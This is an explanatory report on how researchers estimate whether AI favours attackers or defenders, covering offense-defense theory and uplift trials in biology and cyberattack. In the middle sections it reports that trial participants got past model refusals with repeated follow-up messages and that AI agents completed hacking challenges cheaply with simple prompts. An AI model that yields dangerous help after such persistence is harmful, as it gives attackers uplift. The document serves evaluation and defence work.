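# Methods for measuring whether AI favors attackers or defenders

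## What the offense-defense balance is and what an estimate must specify

The offense-defense balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. When attack is easy, each state has a reason to strike first and to fear that its neighbor will, but both can wait if defense is easy. Scholars later applied the idea to computer security. More recently they have applied it to artificial intelligence, because one AI system can often serve both sides. For example, a company can use a model that finds software flaws to repair them, and a criminal can use the same model to break in.

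Developers deciding who gets a powerful model first, and governments deciding which defenses to fund, need to estimate whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They usually need a separate estimate for each harm domain, a class of harmful activity with its own attackers, targets and defenses, such as cyberattack, biological attack or fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, defines the offense-defense balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and adds that a shift toward offense makes harm more likely or more damaging. This definition is too general for measurement, so an estimate must also specify what the attacker is trying to do and how to count costs.

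### The ratio of costs

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the investment an attacker needs to take a defender's territory, divided by the defender's investment in its forces. A larger ratio favors defense. If a country spends $10 billion guarding a border and an invader would need to spend $30 billion to get across, the balance is 3. If a new weapon cuts the invader's cost to $15 billion, the balance shifts toward offense, falling to 1.5.

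Outside war, success means something other than taking territory, such as stealing a database, and researchers use hours or skill instead of money where spending is hard to count. People usually assume different ratios for invasions and cyberattacks, and neither assumption holds everywhere. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites the old rule of thumb that an invading army must be three times the size of the defending one, and observes that many people assume attackers have the easier job in cyberspace.

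Who wins depends on each side's resources as well as the balance. At a ratio of 5, an attacker must spend five times as much as the defender to succeed, so one with ten times the defender's budget will get through. At a ratio of 1, an attacker with half the defender's budget will fail. Glaser and Kaufmann therefore treat the balance separately from the two sides' resources.

Readers also have to check whether a larger ratio favors offense or defense. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, uses a ratio R in which a larger value favors offense. With *q* for insecurity, *a* for the attacker's investment in AI and *d* for the defender's, R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d). This is the insecurity that one more unit of attack investment adds, divided by the insecurity that one more unit of defense investment removes. R compares the effects of additional investment, while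 Y/X compares total spending, so the two can favor different sides. A bank that has already bought every defense that works well may be very expensive to rob, yet its next dollar of security may reduce insecurity by less than a robber's next dollar would increase it.

Y/X can also change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) finds that in simple models of ground invasion and of attacks through software flaws, growth in spending favors offense when spending is low and defense when it is high. To see how this can happen, suppose a program has ten flaws, the defender repairs every flaw it finds, and each side has the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. When that chance is 10 percent, the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed about 61 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the figure rises to about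 94 percent, because both sides find many flaws but often different ones. At 99 percent, it drops to about 9 percent, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. An AI system that makes both sides equally better at searching could therefore help attackers or defenders, depending on how hard both were already searching.

### Best play, and how real defenders play

Glaser and Kaufmann assume that each side uses its resources as well as it can. Without that assumption, the ratio would reflect each side's skill as well as the cost of attacking. If an army loses because its commander put the reserves in the wrong place, we learn something about the commander but little about how much it cost to attack.

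The assumption of best play is reasonable in a theory of war between great powers, which have general staffs to plan strategy, but less reasonable for a county hospital. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defense wins at high investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organizations that lag behind in security, points out that this benefits companies only if they actually make the investment. If the attacker invests something and the defender invests nothing, the attacker has the advantage whatever the technology. An estimate that assumes best play therefore shows what defenders could achieve with AI, but it can be badly wrong about what will happen to those who never install it.

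### Measuring the ratio

To measure the balance, Glaser and Kaufmann borrowed a procedure from net assessment, the military practice of comparing two forces by working out how a campaign between them would go. The analyst holds the defending force fixed and works through an attack. If the attack fails, the analyst enlarges the attacking force and tries again. Y is the cost of the smallest attacking force that wins.

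They illustrate this with Barry Posen's analysis of a possible Warsaw Pact attack on NATO in Europe. On their reading, it implies that an attacker with a force advantage of 1.2 to 1 would probably fail, so the balance there was higher than 1.2. (This treats a ratio of forces as a ratio of costs, which requires that a unit of force cost about the same on both sides.) A failed attack cannot show how much higher the balance is. Tests of AI have the same limit. If an AI agent with a $100 budget fails to break into a test network, the cost of breaking in is above $100, but it might be $110 or $1 million.

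Critics had doubted that anyone could measure the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Jack Levy complained in 1984 that the concept was too vague because writers used it for four different things: the ease of conquest, the properties of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first. The strategist Colin Gray objected that war is too uncertain for anyone to calculate its outcome in advance. Glaser and Kaufmann answered Levy by choosing one meaning and defining it. They answered Gray by arguing that a rough estimate is often enough. Military planners make such estimates anyway, and a state deciding whether it can defend itself may only need to know whether the ratio is closer to 3 or to 1.

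Whether that reply holds depends on the question. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two is good enough to distinguish a ratio of 5 from a ratio of 0.5, but not to detect that AI has moved the ratio by 20 percent. In cybersecurity, the errors can be much larger than a factor of two. Lohn notes that published cost estimates for offensive cyber operations span six orders of magnitude. Part of that spread presumably comes from lumping very different operations together, which is a reason to specify the operation before estimating its cost.

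The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton is even more doubtful. *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) argued that analysts are unlikely to produce usefully precise estimates of a cyber operation's chance of success or its minimum cost. Each computer system is complex in its own way, so the cost of breaking into one is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into another. Victims hide many breaches, and intruders rarely disclose their false starts, which add to the cost. The reviewer had suggested getting the numbers from wargames and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks and defenses. Slayton had already asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise in 2015 how many attempts a successful intrusion took. The organizer replied that nobody had counted, because counting would have distracted the attackers, and that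 the exercise was in any case an artificial situation designed to teach.

AI has made the counting easier, since an automated agent can log every command, including those that led nowhere, but it has not reduced the artificiality. External validity, meaning whether a result holds for people, systems and times other than those studied, is a problem for every method of estimating the balance.

### Value as well as cost

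*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) proposes a different definition, which compares the value of an offensive operation minus its cost with the value of the defensive operation minus its cost. The balance defined this way applies only to a particular operation between two particular adversaries, not to cyberspace as a whole.

Suppose a hospital spends $500,000 a year on security, and a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' files and demands payment, needs $50,000 to break in. Y/X is 0.1, which heavily favors offense, and if the gang expects a $2 million ransom, it attacks. Now suppose the hospital already has good backups, paid for out of the same budget, and would pay a ransom of at most $20,000. Y/X is still 0.1, but the attack loses money. An attack can also go ahead when Y/X favors defense. In Slayton's calculation for Stuxnet, the US-Israeli sabotage of Iran's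 nuclear program, the attack probably cost more than the defense, but both sides valued the prize so highly that cost is unlikely to have decided the matter.

The two definitions also treat skill differently. Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition sets it aside by assuming that both sides act as well as they can. Slayton argues that costs depend mainly on how skillfully organizations manage complicated technology, and that cyberattacks currently succeed mostly because defenders manage it poorly and attackers have simpler goals. A badly run IT department therefore counts heavily toward the balance only under Slayton's definition. This difference matters for AI because AI might supply skill to organizations that lack it.

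The cost ratio is easier to use in experiments because researchers can record hours and dollars, whereas they mostly have to guess what a stolen blueprint is worth to a foreign government. But Slayton is right to require a specific operation and specific adversaries under either definition, because Y can't be estimated until the attacker and target are specified.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat society as a whole as the defender, because releasing an advanced model affects everybody and not just one pair of rivals. This suits the question a developer faces before a release, but it gives a researcher nothing to measure directly, since society has no single security budget to serve as X. A society-wide judgment has to come from adding up narrower ones because, as Corsi and colleagues note,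 the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another.

### The level and the shift

An estimate must specify whether it measures the level of the balance, such as whether cyberspace favors the attacker, or a shift in it, such as whether AI has made things easier for the attacker. People often answer one question when asked the other. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, separated the two when it assessed AI and cyberattack. In its assessment, attackers have long had structural advantages, but AI has so far helped defenders on balance, though that may not last.

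Lohn argues that the shift is more useful to know than the level, because policymakers want to push the balance toward defense wherever it currently stands. The shift is also easier to study, because a researcher can compare people who have AI with similar people who have only ordinary tools. The difference in what they achieve is called uplift. But the level also matters. If AI halves the cost of an attack from $10 million to $5 million, and every group that wants to carry it out has less than $1 million, little changes. If AI halves the cost from $2,000 to $1,000, many more groups may be able to afford the attack.

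An estimate of a shift in the balance must also count AI's effects on both attackers and defenders. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and the defenses against it cost $200,000, so the ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 0.5. If AI halves the attacker's cost, the ratio falls to 0.25. If AI also lets the defender buy the same protection for $100,000, the ratio returns to 0.5. Much published work counts only the attackers' gains. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for instance, estimates the harm from AI-assisted attackers with defenders' gains set to zero. It calls the result gross harm, describes it as an upper bound, and calls for a matching model of defense. Such a figure is useful for setting a safety threshold, but it is not an estimate of the balance.

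Harm can increase even when the offense-defense balance does not change. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system's open vulnerabilities as a queue, which they leave when somebody deals with them. The expected length of the queue grows a great deal when only attackers have AI, but it does not change when AI speeds up both attack and defense by a factor of four. In that second case, four times as many vulnerabilities still pass through the queue each year, and if the same share of them ends in a successful attack, there are four times as many successful attacks. Someone counting damage per year would then report an increase, while someone measuring the ratio of attack to defense would report no change, and both would be correct.

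### What an estimate must state

An estimate of the shift therefore has to specify the attacker, the target, the outcome, the period, the AI system, and whether defenders have had time to adapt. "AI helps hackers" specifies none of these. An estimate that includes them all, and is specific enough to test, would be "In the first half of 2026, criminals without programming skills who used a particular freely available model needed half as many hours to steal patient records from small hospitals that had not yet changed their defenses."

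An estimate must specify the attacker because AI helps skilled attackers least. A model that turns a novice into a passable hacker may do nothing for a state intelligence service. The estimate must also specify the target, because targets differ in money and staff. A large technology firm employs people to watch its networks around the clock, while a small water utility may employ nobody to do this.

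Researchers must measure both sides against the same outcome, and should choose it before they look at the data (an outcome fixed in this way is called an endpoint). Otherwise they could easily compare attackers' success at finding flaws with defenders' success at writing repairs, and declare a winner from two unrelated scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that offense and defense need not share a performance scale. One model may be slightly better at discovering flaws while another is better at detecting intruders, and the outcome depends on how the two interact. For the same reason, knowing that a capability will soon spread to cheap models is not enough to determine which side it will favor.

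A description of the AI system should include not only the model's name but also the tools around it, its price, its safeguards and, above all, who can use it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is unusually clear about this. It tracks publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and concerns one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which a known group of large US technology firms received early. If criminals had received the model on the same day, the study would have estimated something different.

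The item authors most often leave out is how much time attackers and defenders have had to adapt. Lohn observes that installing a fix for a software flaw has historically been slower than writing one, because updates interrupt work, require restarts and sometimes break things. A study done a week after a new AI model appears may catch attackers using it against systems whose owners have not yet reacted. The same study a year later could find that the flaws have been fixed, or that attackers have moved on to something better. Neither date is the correct one, but readers need to know when the study was done.

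### Why "cyber" has no single answer

Lohn's review tried to reach one verdict for a whole domain, cyberspace. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that cyberspace favors offense and nine that it favors defense, then added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict from a paper by Jason Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. For each argument and proposition, Lohn asked how advances in AI would strengthen or weaken it. The review identified 44 expected effects of AI but no overall winner.

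Many of the arguments conflict because they apply to different stages of an attack. The list for offense includes "attackers only need one success," while the list for defense includes "attackers must penetrate all defenses." An attacker needs only one unprotected entry point to get into a network, but getting from there to the payroll database without setting off an alarm may take a dozen further steps, any of which can fail. An AI system that tries ten thousand entry points helps the attacker get in, and one that reads every alert makes the later steps harder.

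The effect of computing power also depends on the type of attack. Inside their own networks, defenders can run models as large as they can afford. An intruder must either use a model small enough to run unnoticed on the victim's machines or exchange data with a remote server and risk discovery. This favors the defender during a long intrusion, but it is irrelevant to a fraudulent email, which the sender can write on any computer. Access to expertise through AI helps both small firms that could never hire a security team and terrorist groups that could never hire a hacker. Some of the 44 effects have no clear direction even when considered individually. For example, AI may write code that is more secure or less secure.

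Lohn distinguishes six types of attacker (states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders) and five types of target, from national governments to individuals. The analysis also includes four levels of AI advancement, from the fallible assistants of early 2025 to systems limited only by mathematics and physics, and three degrees of control over who has access. Together, these categories produce 360 separate questions, even before anyone chooses an outcome to measure. Many are unimportant, and some surely share an answer. But the answer for criminals attacking small firms with a freely available model may not match the answer for a state attacking a defense contractor with a secret one.

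Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they are based on arguments about AI's expected effects rather than measurements. The lowest level of AI in the scheme, a model too unreliable to work alone, described the AI of the time and is already outdated. The case against a single verdict does not depend on that level. If anything, more capable AI strengthens the case, because more of the 44 effects can operate at once.

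Narrower questions do have answers, and researchers look for them in several ways. An uplift trial on attackers gives some participants AI and others only ordinary tools, then compares how far each group gets with a harmful task or a safe stand-in for one. An uplift trial on defenders does the same for protective work. A paired uplift study combines matching trials of attackers and defenders that measure the same endpoint. In a live exercise, a red team attacks and a blue team defends, with people or AI agents on either side, and each team must respond to the other. In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, including whom to attack and when, and face the consequences under set rules. Cost models add up what attackers and defenders must spend, and come closest to calculating Y/X. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to obtain, test and pool specialists' probability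 estimates, usually for quantities nobody has been able to measure.

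## Trials that measure how much AI helps attackers

In an attacker uplift trial, researchers recruit people to stand in for attackers and randomly assign some of them to use AI. A trial usually covers only part of an attack.

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 novices to carry out tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers ran into nearly every problem such trials face, so their design is a good guide to the method.

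### Recruiting stand-ins and choosing a task

Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists for these trials, so they use volunteers. Hong and colleagues advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is an Amazon study of how well non-experts can plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. In three of the four fields, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. More than 2,000 people registered, and 527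 ended up in the study.

Students paid by the hour to take part in a trial have different motives and constraints from an attacker with a grievance and months to spare. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, and found that this mismatch limits external validity. It can bias the estimate of uplift in either direction. A committed attacker may keep going long after a student would quit, but the student works in a fully equipped laboratory and doesn't have to hide the work.

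The task has to be safe but still resemble a harmful one. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US and drew up criteria for such tasks. After safety, they put most weight on "resolution", which means that few or no people should be able to finish the task without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help. The task should also match a specific threat, split into segments that people can attempt separately, and produce results that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgment. Their own task fell short on resolution because three of the five participants without AI completed it, although staff had helped anyone who got stuck.

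Hong and colleagues chose five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. They used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The preregistered main endpoint was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Even this long trial left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous process. One practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on unstudied routes.

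### Deciding who gets AI

Comparisons without random assignment can mislead. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking contest in which about 73 percent of the teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, against 46 percent of the human-only teams. But the two kinds of team had registered separately. People who enter an AI agent in a hacking contest may be keener or more skilled than the average entrant, which could explain part of the 27-point gap.

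In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 people to an AI group and 76 to a control group that could use only the internet. The AI group could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Before the assignment, all participants took the same four-hour course in using AI. If only the AI group had taken it, the trial would have measured the combined effect of the course and the models. The right amount of training depends on who the participants are meant to represent. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that people who had never used AI would probably show little uplift, but that they might succeed after six months of practice.

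The researchers have to keep the control group from using AI. One practitioner expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because patients can rarely get the drug elsewhere. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI websites and AI search summaries, and let people read online forums but not post questions. They also banned homework. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusions.

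When people in the control group secretly use AI, the trial underestimates how much AI helps. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10 percent to 20 percent. If a fifth of the control group uses it, that group's success rate rises to 12 percent, and AI appears to multiply the success rate by 1.67 instead of 2.

Even when the block on AI works perfectly, the comparison is becoming less realistic, because search engines now have AI built in and few real attackers will ever work without it. A comparison with a control group that has no AI measures AI's total contribution, which is the right figure for how the balance has shifted since chatbots appeared. To measure what a new model adds for people who already have last year's, researchers need to give the control group last year's model.

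### Scoring without knowing who had AI

Participants know whether they have AI, which may make them try harder or give up sooner, but the people who score the results don't need to know. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples, mixed those of both groups together and passed them to staff who could not tell which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered one success threshold after the study ended, but before they learned who had been in which group.

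Scoring written plans depends more on the graders' judgment. In the Amazon study, at least four experts scored each attack plan without knowing whether AI had contributed to it. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range. It had to meet both conditions for people who planned with AI from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. Only the uplift in radiological planning met this standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect what experts think would work.

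When the endpoint is success or failure, researchers usually summarize the result as a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = (share of the AI group that succeeds) ÷ (share of the control group that succeeds)

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate. Both shares should include everyone assigned, even people who dropped out. If AI keeps struggling participants from quitting, an analysis of only those who stayed would compare an AI group that includes struggling participants with a control group whose struggling participants have left. Hong and colleagues therefore counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not finishing.

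The risk ratio gives a rough estimate of the change in Y, the attacker's cost. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of working, an attacker who succeeds 6.6 percent of the time needs about 15 attempts per success. Doubling the success rate halves the number of attempts, and so halves Y. This estimate ignores that real attackers learn from their failures and sometimes get caught.

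### Refusals and unskilled use

Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the AI's safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. In a cyberattack trial that the research organization RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the models could still refuse requests. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the trial's participants with AI met refusals, and that 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past them.

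Refusals lower the estimate. Suppose again that 10 percent of people succeed without AI and 20 percent succeed with an AI that always cooperates. If refusals leave half of the AI group without help, that group's success rate falls to 15 percent and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The lower ratio is right for criminals who use the product as sold and can't get around its safeguards, while the higher one is right for those who can, or who run a similar model that has no safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which safeguards were active, because readers can't otherwise tell which of these ratios a test has produced.

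Safeguards don't always make it hard to get sensitive information from a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting such information from models with safeguards. But safeguards can improve quickly. Amazon updated its filters and trained its model to resist the kinds of request that had helped with radiological planning, and the model then no longer crossed any of the thresholds. Providers sometimes change safeguards in the middle of a study. A practitioner planning a cyberattack trial told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

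Participants who use AI badly also lower the estimate of how much it helps. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and took part in the laboratory trial, notes that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. Some of Hong's participants barely used AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Still, heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. That is weak evidence about whether using AI more would help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. After months of practice, novices may get much more from AI than they did in these trials.

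### What the laboratory trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

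The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8 percent succeeding with AI and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without, a larger and statistically significant gap. This comparison deserves less weight because AI may have influenced who kept attending.

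Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. For 21 of the steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

Because so few people finished the whole sequence, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86 percent that the true figure is above 1. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more people had finished. Still, the upper end of the range makes it unlikely that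 the models of mid-2025 multiplied novices' chance of success at such tasks by much more than 2.6.

### Effects that a trial can miss

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80 or 90 percent. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 percent, assuming that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the AI group to do so. The tasks turned out to be much harder than either estimate implied, and so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

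The calculation is short. Take 76 people in each group, a control rate of 6.6 percent, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which looks only for improvement. Suppose the true rate with AI is 20 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.054

To count as significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors. For 80 percent of trials to clear that bar, the true gap must be another 0.842 standard errors above it:

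(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.054 ≈ 0.134

Adding 13.4 points to 6.6 percent gives 20 percent, so the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI tripled the completion rate. By the same method, it had about a 39 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated similar chances, 36 percent for a doubling of the odds of completion and 73 percent for a tripling.

The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect. A trial of this size would miss a doubling more than half the time, and a doubling would matter a great deal to anyone estimating the balance between attackers and defenders. Detecting a doubling 80 percent of the time would require about 250 people in each group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants across all groups.

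### Whether small trials should test hypotheses at all

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift researchers should stop pursuing statistical power. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to mean much. They also think nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer to base a regulation on. They would prefer researchers to watch closely, record every mistake at every stage and work out how AI changes what people do.

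Their pilot gives some support to this view. Four of the five participants with AI completed all three days of work within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. A final laboratory test confirmed the product for only three participants with AI and two without. With groups this small, these differences are very weak evidence. Even if all five AI users had finished, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 22 percent of the time. Watching people was more informative. While preparing the pilot, the team saw an AI model with video and voice repeatedly give volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Confusion over equipment looked like a common point of failure, so the team suggested that developers might hinder misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory machines.

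*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite position on testing. Its 33 guidelines include choosing the sample size through a power analysis and requiring a p-value below 0.005, not the usual 0.05, before making a new claim about AI's effects. The paper's reasoning is that early studies in a young field set precedents and that companies and governments act on them. The guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, so both sides value observation but disagree about whether a study too small for statistical testing is good enough.

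Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that a significance test on ten people is a waste of time. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and power analysis can show how many are needed. Their rule of thumb does without power analysis and can suggest too small a group. For a very persistent attacker, who has only a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest an AI group of about 100 to catch uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. A group of that size would still have a 37 percent chance of containing no such case.

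The stricter standard is expensive, however. At the 0.005 level, detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would take about 540 people per group, seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had. METR puts the cost of their trial at $1.9 million, plus more than a year of work by a team of four. Following the guidelines' advice to report the size of the effect and its confidence interval, and to drop the labels "significant" and "non-significant," adds no expense. Someone estimating the balance can use a range of 0.24 to 2.62, whereas "non-significant" on its own could describe either a precise finding of no effect or a trial that produced very little information.

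### Why on-screen results look so different

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues. They tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also completed four of the sets, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

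This trial was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific or technical background worked through many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. A few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses make the exact figure less certain, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

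Differences between the models don't explain the gap either, since both trials used the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Yet the range for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, just below where the on-screen range begins. Part of the reason is that the on-screen ratio is based on correct answers and the laboratory ratio on finished procedures. An attacker who can't do the physical work gains little from more correct answers.

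The on-screen tasks also leave out part of the novice's job, because somebody has already identified the problem and written it down clearly. The participant can paste it into a model and hand in the reply. In a laboratory, a novice whose experiment has failed must notice the failure, guess which details matter, describe them and recognize bad advice. Hong and colleagues similarly note that standard tests of AI in biology use questions that experts wrote in technical language.

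Physical skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In molecular cloning, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group, but was about equally likely to request the right ones.

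Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices who used them, so the novice can be the weaker part of the pair on computer-based tasks. A person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory, but much of a cyberattack consists of typing commands, which an AI agent can do without human help.

### The RAND trial of cyberattack

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, including novices and people with technical backgrounds. They gave half of the participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

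Most of the differences between people with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the two harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This fits other research in which AI helps the least skilled most, but the evidence here is thin. If 40 novices with AI and 40 without had tried the chain, and about half had finished, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points in either direction. Showing that novices gain more than technical participants is harder still. The 2026 guidelines estimate that comparing gains between subgroups takes about four times as many participants as comparing people with and without AI.

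Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The study calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. If this is right, the chatbots of 2025 did more to create new attackers than to improve existing ones. That would matter most to small organizations, which rely on unskilled attackers giving up early.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference is statistically significant. Leaving out people who didn't finish also loses some of the benefit of randomizing. If AI enables slower people to finish, their long times make the AI group look slower, and the true gain in speed could be larger.

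### How results expire

Four weeks after RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved all of them, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

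This was a demonstration with no novices and no control group, so it gives no risk ratio. In at least one case, an agent also saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target. But nearly everyone had failed the harder chains a few months earlier, and these details cannot account for a change that large. The earlier trial remains good evidence about people who asked a 2025 chatbot for advice, but it became a poor guide to what a novice could do once agents could carry out the attack themselves. The challenges have also lost much of their value as a test, since a task that every agent solves can't distinguish a good agent from a better one. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests against active defenders instead.

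UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found rapid improvement. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, and each generation did better than the one before. Performance also rose when the models could use more computing while working. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the operator. A result can therefore go out of date even if nobody releases a new model, because cheaper computing lets attackers run the old one for longer.

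Biology trials have the same problem, and they take longer to run. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models during the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave participants two new releases before it ended. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, companies had already replaced the models tested, and users had more practice with AI than the participants had during the trial.

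Findings of little or no uplift become outdated fastest, because a better model or a more practiced user can overturn them. A finding of large uplift lasts longer, at least until the developer tightens the safeguards, and longer still if anyone can download the model and keep a copy. The control group's results may stay useful longest. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. Researchers can now compare later trials with the control group's measured rate of 6.6 percent, provided the tasks and participants are similar.

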